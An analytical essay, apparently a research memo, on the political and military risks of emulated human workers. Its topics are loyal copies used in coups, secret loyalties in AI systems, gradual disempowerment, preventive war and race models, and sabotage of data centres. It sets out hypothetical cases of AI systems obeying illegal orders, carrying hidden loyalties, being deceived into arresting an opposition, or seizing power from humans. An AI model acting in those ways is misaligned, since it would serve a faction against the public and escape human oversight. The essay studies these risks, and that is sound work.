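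Hanson and Shulman disagree less about deletion than this suggests. Hanson's plumber ends all but one of his thousand copies every day, and the summary of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* predicts that most emulations will be short-lived copies like these. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, adds that Hanson expects emulation society to be much more conformist than ours. In a note added to his post, Hanson also accepted that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained person, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier to cooperate.

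They disagree about three things: how much useful learning a reset destroys, whether shared values achieve anything that contracts can't, and how large a loyal group can grow before it becomes inefficient. Nobody has evidence from real copies on any of these, but the time lost to resets depends on the job. Suppose a copy works 40 hours before each reset. A guard who needs a half-hour briefing would lose about 1 per cent of her time, while a detective who first has to read a case file for 30 hours would lose three quarters of hers. The detective's employer could avoid this by saving her after she has read the file, but the file might have changed her mind about something, so the testers would have to test her again.

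Hanson's objections are strongest against the prediction that superorganisms would take over a competitive market. They are weaker against the possibility that a state would use one as a loyal police force, because a ruler who fears a coup may be willing to accept guards who are less adaptable than they could be, and can pay for them out of taxes.

In his Econlib review, Caplan expected employers to get obedience more simply, by copying humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. He thought emulations selected for docility would pose no serious threat to humanity. Hanson told one of the review's readers that control isn't always so easy, and gave shareholders' control over public companies as an example. Docility also differs from loyalty, since a docile police officer might work just as readily for a thief or for whoever had just overthrown the government.

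### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Today even dictators depend on other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to hide what they do. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the two refusals made the order very damaging to Nixon.

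Davidson and colleagues worry that AI workers might have no such reluctance. In one of their scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The head of state then gives an illegal order, and some of the robots obey. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this by default, because military systems would get a lot of scrutiny. But leaders would have reasons to push for AI that obeyed them, and it's hard to specify what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. Even partial automation might be enough, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

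They also describe secret loyalties, where an AI system might appear to serve the public while working for the executive who had it built, and could pass the same loyalty on to the systems it helped to develop. With emulated workers, the equivalent would be a spy who became the template. An army that copied its officers from that template would have a whole corps of spies, rather than the one bad officer that a spy would be in a human army.

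A leader who replaced people with machines would also be taking a risk. A reader discussing the report *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the leader would then have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use humans to control it.

Governments could also become less responsive to their citizens without anybody plotting a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens fairly well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They draw on Charles Tilly, who traced how this need made governments more responsive. States that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, so it can't mistreat their families and neighbours too badly.

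As AI took over this work, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to care about the results. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push them toward replacing people with AI, since a government that kept humans in its army and ministries might fall behind one that didn't. Surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grew. The public might be pleased at first, because crime and petty corruption could fall.

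In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect a state that taxes AI companies rather than its people's work to stop paying for schools and welfare, because it no longer gains from educating its people. They compare it to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI would have a stronger effect than oil because it keeps improving, never runs out and can also replace soldiers and officials.

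Both arguments assume very extensive automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while states still needed most of their citizens' work, much of the old bargain would survive. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

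### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments earn money from oil whether or not their citizens work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with large oil and mineral exports relative to their economies tended to be less democratic. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support.

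Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such studies compare different countries when they should follow each country over time. Otherwise they imply that Venezuela would have turned out like Denmark if it hadn't found oil. A better comparison is Colombia, which was part of the same country as Venezuela until 1830 and never had much oil. Both were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. The published version (2011) followed countries over much longer periods than earlier studies. It found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and in many of its tests resources seemed to help democracy.

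Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. The data go back to 1800, but no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the profits in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to go to rulers.

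The effect on democracy appeared at about the same time. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing over $500 worth per person. Most resource-rich countries did become more democratic over time, which Haber and Menaldo took as a sign that resources did no harm, but Andersen and Ross point out that countries without oil had moved further in the same direction.

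Later work mostly supports Ross's side. Lall reanalysed the data after filling in missing values statistically, and also found that oil held back democracy only after the nationalisations. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 had become more democratic. That count could reflect a worldwide trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had also risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend, and by about 20 points for larger producers.

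Oil income therefore probably helps autocrats stay in power when the government controls it. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that Norway, Canada and Denmark show no sign of a curse, and that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. The share of revenue that comes from resources is not enough to predict how a country will be governed. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, but Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found its oil.

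Oil doesn't always leave people poor, either. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births between 1971 and 2010. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Equatorial Guinea's resource income per person was similar to Oman's, about $8,000 a year, yet its infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats built welfare states when they seriously feared revolt and otherwise kept the money.

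This explanation makes loyal copies more worrying than oil. An oil state can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs human soldiers and police, and its people can still rebel. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Omani children benefited a lot from their government's fear of rebellion. A government with an army of loyal copies might have no such fear.

The history of oil also suggests that who owns the copies matters. Oil began to hold back democracy when governments took the profits from private companies, and some research in Haber and Menaldo's survey found that privately owned oil was good for democracy. Shulman expected a government to seize the first successful emulation firm. A seizure might be more dangerous for that country's citizens than leaving the firm in private hands, although a private owner with a loyal workforce could also be a threat.

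### When the workers are people

Emulated workers, unlike oil, could go on strike. A government that lived off their labour would depend on people again, and by Tilly's reasoning they should be able to bargain for rights as earlier workers and soldiers did. Many would remember being citizens and expect to be treated as such, and the vote would be an obvious demand.

Copies' bargaining power would depend largely on how long they ran before being reset. Workers need time to organise a strike, and they need to remember their employer's broken promises to know that they have a grievance. Copies returned to a saved state every week to keep their values from drifting could do neither.

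A ruler could also find out in advance who would obey. Today a general who plans a coup can't be sure which units will fire on a crowd, and this uncertainty probably prevents some coups. With emulated soldiers, the general could test copies on a staged crowd and choose another template if they refused to fire. This would work only if the staging was convincing, and a soldier who knew about such tests might behave differently. A parliament could use the same method to check that the army's template would refuse an illegal order.

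Even a soldier who passed parliament's test could be deceived. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems usually know less than humans about their situation, so people can mislead them about recent events. Copies that are reset would have the same problem. Twenty years after her scan, an officer would remember politics only up to the day she was scanned, and would learn about everything since then from a briefing written by the government. If the government falsely told her that the opposition had rigged an election, she might arrest its leaders, believing she was defending the constitution.

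Emulated workers might also want a share of what humans own. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson compares humans in an emulation economy to today's retirees. He argues that workers don't rob retirees partly because robbing them would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Shulman was less confident, noting in 2008 that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the murder and robbery of a relatively prosperous minority, and that humans living off their investments among billions of poor copies would be such a minority.

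Caplan added that emulations might think so fast that a great many generations would pass in one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of taking humans' property, the chance in any one year would be about 40 per cent, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year. At five times human speed, a 25-year generation would take five years, and the annual chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Copies who lived for only a week would have little time to plan a revolt, so the danger would come mainly from the longer-lived ones who trained and commanded them.

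## Would emulated workers make war more likely?

A government with loyal copies could threaten other countries as well as its own citizens. Emulated workers would probably make war more likely if they shifted power between countries within months or a few years, because a country that expected to fall behind might attack while it still could. Even then, nuclear weapons would keep an all-out war between major powers unlikely. Sabotage of laboratories and data centres seems more likely, and it could escalate.

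### Why a weakening country might attack first

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful deal should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength, which makes it hard to tell what the other side would accept. Another is that they may agree about everything, including who would win, and still not trust each other to keep a deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

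Suppose countries A and B share something worth 1 in each of ten periods, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on. Today each has an even chance of winning. But B has begun to run emulated workers, and from the second period A's chance will be only 0.1. A war costs each side 0.2, once. If A fights now, it can expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.2 = 4.8.

B can expect the same, so both would do better to split everything equally for ten periods, which would give them 5 each. The trouble is that B can't bind itself to an equal split. From the second period on, B could expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.2 = 7.9 from a war over the remaining nine periods, so it won't settle for less. The most it can credibly leave for A is 9 − 7.9 = 1.1. Even if B hands over the whole of the first period, peace gives A at most

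1 + 1.1 = 2.1.

So A attacks, although B would rather not fight and neither government has misunderstood anything. As Fearon points out, A can have reason to attack even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once B was stronger.

If war costs each side 3, fighting now is worth only 5 − 3 = 2 to A. B can expect 8.1 − 3 = 5.1 from a later war, so it can credibly leave A up to 3.9. Peace is then worth up to 4.9 to A, so A is deterred from attacking. With these odds, A has a reason to attack only if the two sides' costs add up to less than 3.1.

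The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same problem behind preventive wars, coups and long civil wars. Power shifts too far and too fast for the side gaining it to compensate the side losing it. If the declining side, A, saw its chance of winning fall by only 0.05 a period, the rising side, B, could keep the peace even if war would destroy little. B would give A 95 per cent of the first period's value, 85 per cent of the second's, and so on, and A would never do better by fighting. Emulation would shift power this slowly if everyone had to wait for cheaper computers, but with a large hardware overhang most of the shift could come within a year.

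B could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. In the example where war does little damage, A has no reason to attack if B sends it enough chips and templates to keep A's chance of winning above 0.4.

Chips would be safer to share than templates, because B could ship chips in batches but couldn't transfer a template in parts. Powell shows that countries can peacefully trade away a source of military power in small steps, but that a single transfer can cause a war if it changes the odds of winning enough. If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, Powell's formula implies that a transfer would have to change those odds by at least 25 percentage points to make fighting certain. One engineer's template probably wouldn't do that.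 The templates of an entire weapons laboratory might, if the country receiving them already had large data centres.

Scholars disagree about how often countries fight for preventive reasons. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon thinks the fear of decline usually leads to war only in combination with something else, such as a misjudgement of what the other side will do. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, which made them more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would stand aside while Austria dealt with Serbia.

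Emulation would create many opportunities for misjudgement. Suppose A doesn't know whether B's project will work. If it fails, A's chance of winning a war stays at 0.5 and peace is worth up to 5.7 to A. If it succeeds, peace is worth at most 2.1. When war would cause only small losses, A will attack if it thinks B's chance of success is more than one in four, because nothing B can credibly offer is then worth, on average, the 4.8 that A expects from attacking. A false alarm could therefore be enough to start a war. When each side would lose 3 by fighting, A doesn't attack even if it is certain that B will succeed.

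B might find it hard to correct A's beliefs. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were about even. The Japanese knew much more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe them, and explaining their plan for winning would have spoiled it. A government with a secret emulation project would have a similar problem. It could prove its strength by showing what its copies could do, but this would help rivals imitate or sabotage the project. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI far more capable than humans and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has it, mostly because of the commitment problem.

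### A country that could lose 90 per cent of its people

Deterrence works in the example because war would bring heavy losses. Shulman described a society that such losses might not deter. He imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who each want to live. Whichever struck first would wipe out the other, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If the society of individuals attacked, each of them would face a 90 per cent chance of death. The members of a superorganism accept deletion every working day, so Shulman argued that for them such losses would be no worse than normal, as long as the victor could soon build new hardware to run replacements.

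In the worked example, this means setting one side's cost of war to zero.

| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Fighting now gives A | Peace gives A at most | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.9 | no |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 4.9 | yes, narrowly |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | yes, narrowly |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.9 | yes |

It doesn't matter much which country stops fearing war. If A does, it has nothing to lose by attacking. If B does, A still fears war but can trust B's promises less, because B would be willing to fight later for a better deal.

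However, a superorganism's losses wouldn't really be zero, because chips are much harder to replace than copies. Suppose each period is a year, and a victor that has lost 90 per cent of its hardware can double what is left every year. It would produce 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent of its normal output in the next four years, and so lose about two and a half years' output. That is close to the loss of 3 that prevented war. If hardware doubled every month, the victor would lose only two and a half months' output, or about 0.2, and deterrence would depend entirely on the other side's fear of war. Shulman assumed growth about that fast, but such growth is very unlikely, so leaders who cared nothing for individual copies would still have good reason to avoid this war.

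They would also have to consider that a victor reduced to a tenth of its strength would be at the mercy of any country that had stayed out of the war. A real country would probably also have human citizens, who have no backups.

A milder version of Shulman's argument is more plausible. A government that fought a small war with copies and robots would lose hardware but few voters' sons and daughters. It might therefore start wars it would avoid today, particularly against countries without nuclear weapons.

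### The race to be first

Countries could endanger each other without fighting, by rushing to develop emulation. In "Billion Dollar Bots", James Miller suggested that the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone develop emulation slowly and carefully, but each would hurry whatever the other did, because it could win by hurrying if its rival went slowly and would lose by going slowly if its rival hurried. Miller hoped that America's lead would be large enough to keep China from trying, but doubted it because China was growing so fast.

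*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race of this kind. The model was written for AI but fits emulation if "safety" means checking that the copies are sane and loyal before putting them to work. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its product is safe with probability s, and otherwise a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures how much each team dislikes a rival winning.

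Take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can overtake only by choosing a level of safety below s − Δ, so it would get at most s − Δ by winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore leave the leader alone as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is Δ/e or 1, whichever is lower. Suppose its lead, Δ, is 0.3. If the teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If e is 0.5, the risk is 40 per cent. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can win without taking any risk.

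In this model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If each knows both capabilities, the risk averages 67 per cent, because the leader in a close race knows that it could lose by being careful.

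A narrow lead is dangerous in this model but fairly safe in the preventive-war model. A country close behind has little reason to attack, because its position isn't about to collapse, but its closeness gives the leader a strong reason to skip tests. A country with a long lead has time to test, but it frightens everyone else. If the main rivals in emulation were only a few months apart, as they are in AI, careless development would probably be a bigger danger than preventive war.

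Security scholars have had a similar argument about AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, and notes that the three leading AI companies' policies let them relax their safeguards if competitors do so. Companies once held back finished models for months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test them. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which governments can only guess how far their rivals have got, and thinks fast progress could be safer if everyone could see it.

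The two models partly support each of them. Visible progress would prevent some false alarms, and so some preventive attacks, but it would also show the leader how close its rivals were. Kreps accepts that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, since a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't.

An endless race can also lead to war. Powell points out that a country may attack because deterring its rival indefinitely costs more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose that A and B stay evenly matched, but each has to spend 0.1 per period on chips to keep up. Ten periods of peace are then worth 4 to A. If a war costs 0.2 and the winner can stop buying chips, fighting is worth 4.8. This would matter most if hardware went out of date quickly, so that both sides had to keep replacing it.

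### Fast commanders, crowded data centres and mutual fear

Emulated commanders could also start a war before human leaders understood what was happening. Brundage calls the AI version a "flash war", after the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading helped send stock prices plunging within minutes. Each side's systems would respond to the other's at machine speed, and a hotline between presidents might be too slow to stop them.

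Emulations would be much slower than trading programs. At five times human speed, which may be about the limit on today's hardware, an emulated commander would experience 40 hours while the president slept for eight. That is long enough to prepare an attack, but she could still wait for permission to launch it. The danger would come from governments that gave their copies authority to act alone because they feared the other side had done so. Emulated diplomats could use the extra time too. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have given them 65 days to look for a settlement. Speed seems a much more serious problem with AI, which can react far faster than any emulation described so far.

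Emulated workers would be easier to attack than human ones because so many would be in the same place. Suppose a country keeps 10 million H100-equivalents in 50 equal data centres, with software a thousand times more efficient than the 2026 estimate assumes. Each data centre would hold between 5,000 and 20,000 emulations, and a missile that destroyed one would remove 2 per cent of the emulated workforce. Spreading the emulations out would be hard, because fast emulations that work together need to be close together.

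Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, lists data centres, chip factories, laboratories, power lines and researchers among the likely targets of an attack meant to stop a rival's progress. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. Defenders can bury their buildings or keep spare ones, but they have to pay for this in advance, and the attacker can choose the weakest point.

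An attack on a data centre might kill few humans, and the owner could restart the emulations from backups on other chips. This would make the attack less terrible than bombing a city, but also more tempting. The attacker might see it as damage to property, while the victim's government or the surviving copies of the emulations saw it as a massacre.

Groups of copies might also fear one another. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a state with a one-day lead whose emulations worked on their own software and reached 100,000 times human speed within an hour. The state could publish its methods so that everyone else could keep up. But it would then have to trust that no rival was hiding a trick that made its copies ten times faster still, so waiting would be unsafe for everyone.

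Fearon's condition for this kind of war compares the advantage of striking first with the cost of fighting. Let f be A's chance of winning if it attacks and d its chance if B attacks. With a prize worth 10 in total, no peaceful deal can hold if

10 × (f − d) > cost to A + cost to B.

If war costs each side 0.2, an advantage of just over 4 percentage points is enough. If it costs each side 3, the advantage has to exceed 60 points. Yudkowsky's copies might have an advantage that large, but their speed-up is 100,000, and the 2026 hardware estimate allows only about 5. Fearon also found no sign that leaders reasoned this way even in July 1914, when many believed strongly in attacking first. He expects such beliefs to do more to make other disputes harder to settle than to cause wars by themselves.

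Humans might attack emulations for the same reason that A attacks B. Humans would start with the votes, the property and control of the power stations, but would expect to lose influence as the emulations multiplied. The emulations might sincerely promise to respect everyone's pensions, but they couldn't guarantee that they would keep that promise once in charge. Some humans would want to shut them down while they still could. Yudkowsky thought it unrealistic that emulations with ordinary human drives would let slower humans own and trade them for long. Hanson replied that his argument didn't depend on slavery, and that he preferred free emulations who rented their hardware.

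A conflict like this could spread to other countries. In one of Powell's models, a ruling faction starts a foreign war because winning would help it stay in power, even though the war is bad for the country as a whole. A government facing angry citizens and restless copies might be tempted to do the same.

### Could expecting a war bring one about?

Hanson thought that much of this talk was itself dangerous. In "Total Tech Wars", he argued that every new technology makes some people richer than others, so anyone can describe it as a battle. If one country believes its rival is bent on total victory, it will stop trading, stop sharing research and put everything into winning, and the rival will have to respond, so the belief in a total war creates one. Hanson asked those who expected a war over emulation how it differed from other technologies that had greatly enriched whoever had them first.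 He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

Yudkowsky answered that people's expectations decide the outcome only for technologies where a leader would pull far ahead if developers kept secrets but not if they shared. If a technology spreads easily, nobody can take over, whatever people expect. If it gives an overwhelming advantage to whoever makes the next discovery, somebody will get the chance to take over even if everyone shares what they know.

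Emulation probably falls in between, since a firm that sold copies would lose its lead much sooner than a secret government project would. Governments that expected a war would choose the secret project, so Hanson's warning deserves to be taken seriously.

Hanson also expected trade to keep the peace. Emulation firms that traded with each other would lose by fighting, and so would the countries they worked in. In the worked example, trade increases the losses from war. Shulman objected that self-interest protects outsiders only while there is something to gain from trading with them or taxing them, and that human labour might be worth less than it costs to keep a human alive. Miller compared the situation to ten people on an island with a limited supply of food, where each would live longer if the others were dead.

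Miller's island has no production, so its inhabitants lose nothing useful by killing each other. Countries with emulated workers would still depend on foreign suppliers of chips, minerals and machinery, at least for some years. But trade gives only limited protection against war, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. A country that learned to make everything at home with copies and robots would have less to lose from a war than it does now.

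### Would nuclear weapons still keep the peace?

Nuclear weapons offer stronger protection than trade does. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even AI far beyond human ability wouldn't let one nuclear power safely invade another. The invader would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons in one attack or build an almost perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance. The other side could respond with decoys, more submarines, or bombs hidden inside the attacker's own country.

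North Korea shows how little economic size may count. Its population is about 7 per cent of the United States' and its economy is tiny by comparison, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. In the worked example, weapons like these protect A by making war more damaging and by keeping A's position from worsening sharply when B gets more workers, because A can still destroy B's cities.

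Fearon doesn't think nuclear weapons rule out war. They turn a contest of strength into something like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more may win. Nuclear weapons therefore protect vital interests better than distant islands, and they don't protect countries that lack them. Shulman's superorganisms would have an advantage in the auction, because they could accept a higher risk than a government that valued each of its citizens.

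Leaders' beliefs may matter more than whether Fearon is right. A government convinced that a breakthrough was about to make its nuclear weapons useless could attack even if the breakthrough was never going to happen. Mueller stresses this gap between perception and reality, and Brundage thinks the temptation to strike first could become overwhelming.

Fearon is more worried about small groups that use AI to make biological weapons. Emulation would add less to this danger at first, because terrorists who stole a virologist's template would still need a large data centre to run her.

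### Sabotage instead of war

A rival could try to stop an emulation project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and hidden cyberattacks and moving on to physical attacks on data centres if those failed. Since every major power could do this to the others, none could expect its own bid to succeed. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

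The worked example shows why the threat is believable. If A can keep its chance of winning at 0.5 with an operation that costs it 0.2, it does much better than if it lets the chance fall to 0.1, and it avoids a war that would cost 3. The low cost also makes sabotage harder to deter. Mueller points out that an attack that costs little may be worth trying even if it will probably fail, and that threats of punishment work poorly when the victim can't prove who attacked. The victim might retaliate against the wrong country, or conclude that the sabotage was the first stage of an invasion.

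Not every rival would want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then make better use of it. If the technology were emulation instead, a country with this strategy would do better to steal a template than to bomb the laboratory that made it.

Sabotage would be most effective before the first emulation worked. Until then, a project would depend on rare microscopes, carefully preserved tissue and a few hundred specialists, and losing any of them could set it back by years. Once it had a working template, it could store copies in several places, and an attacker could destroy only the chips that ran them. A rival hoping to stop the project would therefore want to act early, when it would be hardest to tell whether the project would succeed. The rival might also struggle to distinguish a military project from medical research,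 since both would need maps of the human brain.

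## Would it be safer to develop emulation early and in the open?

Sabotage and preventive war both become more tempting if emulation arrives suddenly and in one place. Funders and researchers can influence whether it does by choosing how fast to work and how much to publish. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tried to work out which choices would be safest. Their argument depends on computer security as much as on neuroscience.

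Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came soon, while computers were still slow. They are less sure, but think it might also be safer if researchers scanned people's brains before fully understanding how brains work. Emulation would be much more dangerous for relations between states if computing power were easy to steal. Openness would help if developers could secure the computers, but might do harm otherwise. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expect good security to be possible, so they recommend open science and free software.

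Their argument for speed has weakened since 2014, mainly because AI will probably come first, but their argument about security matters more now.

### Why an early start might be gentler

The argument for speed is that the longer computers improve before emulation works, the more copies can run at once when it does (the "hardware overhang"). Shulman and Sandberg made a similar argument about AI in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised that year in *Why early singularities are softer*. They concluded that an early breakthrough would probably be gradual and a late one sudden, and they found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth one. Hanson had reached a similar conclusion about emulation in a 2009 post, "Bad Emulation Advance".

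Shulman and Sandberg offered some evidence that software was holding AI back more than hardware was. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Extra researchers help only so much when each experiment has to wait for the last one, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. AI has improved enormously since 2010, but brain research still advances more slowly than hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that neuroscientists' capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys 32 times as much computing after a decade.

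If the hardware is ready before the science, finishing the science five years sooner would reduce the number of copies that could run at first. The number would fall by a factor of about six if computing prices halve every two years, or about three if they halve every three years. More funding might buy some of that time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the memo that supplied the 2026 hardware estimate, puts spending on emulation research in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. On a naive calculation, $1 billion would buy a decade or more of progress at that rate, although the memo treats this as an overestimate.

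Eckersley also expected later emulations to be faster, and in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), he recommended emulation research partly for that reason. The 2026 memo implies a limit to how much speed a delay could add. At a hundred times human speed, each step of the calculation would last about a microsecond, roughly the time a signal takes to cross the network and return. Unless networks improve a lot, waiting would increase the number of copies much more than their speed.

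An early arrival might still be sudden. Hanson points out in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that the simpler brain cells are, the less detail a scan needs and the easier the other requirements are to meet. If emulation came early because brains were unexpectedly simple, the first project might be able to run a great many copies on existing chips. But funders can't change how complicated brains are, and at any level of complexity, starting earlier means there is less spare hardware when emulation arrives.

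If emulation had worked in 2026, all the world's AI chips could have run only about 2,000 copies, so the start would have been gradual. The memo forecasts that the stock of chips will grow from 40 million to 100 million H100-equivalents during 2027. Moving emulation from 2050 to 2045 wouldn't make computing power scarce again, and it wouldn't protect anyone from the sudden arrival of copyable workers if AI had already supplied them.

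### Should researchers scan people before they can run the scans?

If scanners work long before anyone can run a scan as an emulation, thousands of people's scans could already be in storage when neuroscientists learn the last thing needed to run them. The first emulations could then have many different skills, loyalties and owners, so no single owner of a few templates would control the whole workforce. This is probably why Eckersley and Sandberg think a larger first population might be safer.

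However, a large store of scans would also make emulated workers arrive suddenly. Neuroscience would be the last requirement, so one discovery could make a large and varied workforce available within weeks. Scanning early therefore makes a monopoly less likely but gives everyone less warning. Eckersley and Sandberg call this part of their argument weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

It would also be very expensive. One method considered in the 2026 memo swells brain tissue until the synapses are visible under light microscopes. With optimised equipment, it might cost about $4 billion per brain and use 16,000 microscopes for a year. Even after hundredfold compression, the images of one brain would fill 10 million terabytes. Storing them would take at least $100 million of hardware, and storing a thousand brains would take $100 billion.

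An emulation needs only a few thousand terabytes of information, but researchers have to understand the brain fairly well to know which details they can discard. They might also fail to record something important, such as a chemical marker that turns out to affect memory, and they couldn't go back for it because the scan destroys the brain. Preserving brains chemically and scanning them later would avoid most of these problems, as long as the preservation lost nothing important.

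*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone could upload a brain without working out how it functions. Hanson thinks that accurate models of each type of cell would be enough. In practice, though, if the first emulation is confused or silent, researchers who don't know what a circuit is for may struggle to tell which cell model is wrong.

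### Would emulation research speed up AI instead?

In a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulations might be a safer starting point for building AGI. The United States was about four years ahead of anyone else in building the atom bomb. With a lead like that and emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, a project would have 4,000 years of thinking time to make its AI safe. If the emulations ran at only five times human speed, the same lead would give it 20 years, and a four-month lead would give it 20 months.

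Other people interested in AI risk once liked the general idea. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon was much less sure that emulation could come first, because better computers, brain imaging and neuroscience would also help people build brain-like AI.

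Participants in a 2011 workshop, which Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote up, took this problem more seriously. They put the chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation at 85 per cent. They estimated a roughly 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI designed from scratch came first. They narrowly decided against speeding up emulation. The deciding consideration was that the research would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

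Their figures show how much safer emulation would have to be for the gamble to pay. Take the cases where a push for emulation overtakes AI designed from scratch. Suppose it produces brain-inspired AI 85 per cent of the time and emulation 15 per cent of the time, and let n and w be the chances of a good outcome from each. The push is worthwhile only if

0.85n + 0.15w > 0.14.

w has to be above 37 per cent if n is 10 per cent, and above 65 per cent if n is 5 per cent. Emulation would have to be several times safer than ordinary AI, because most attempts to reach it would produce something else.

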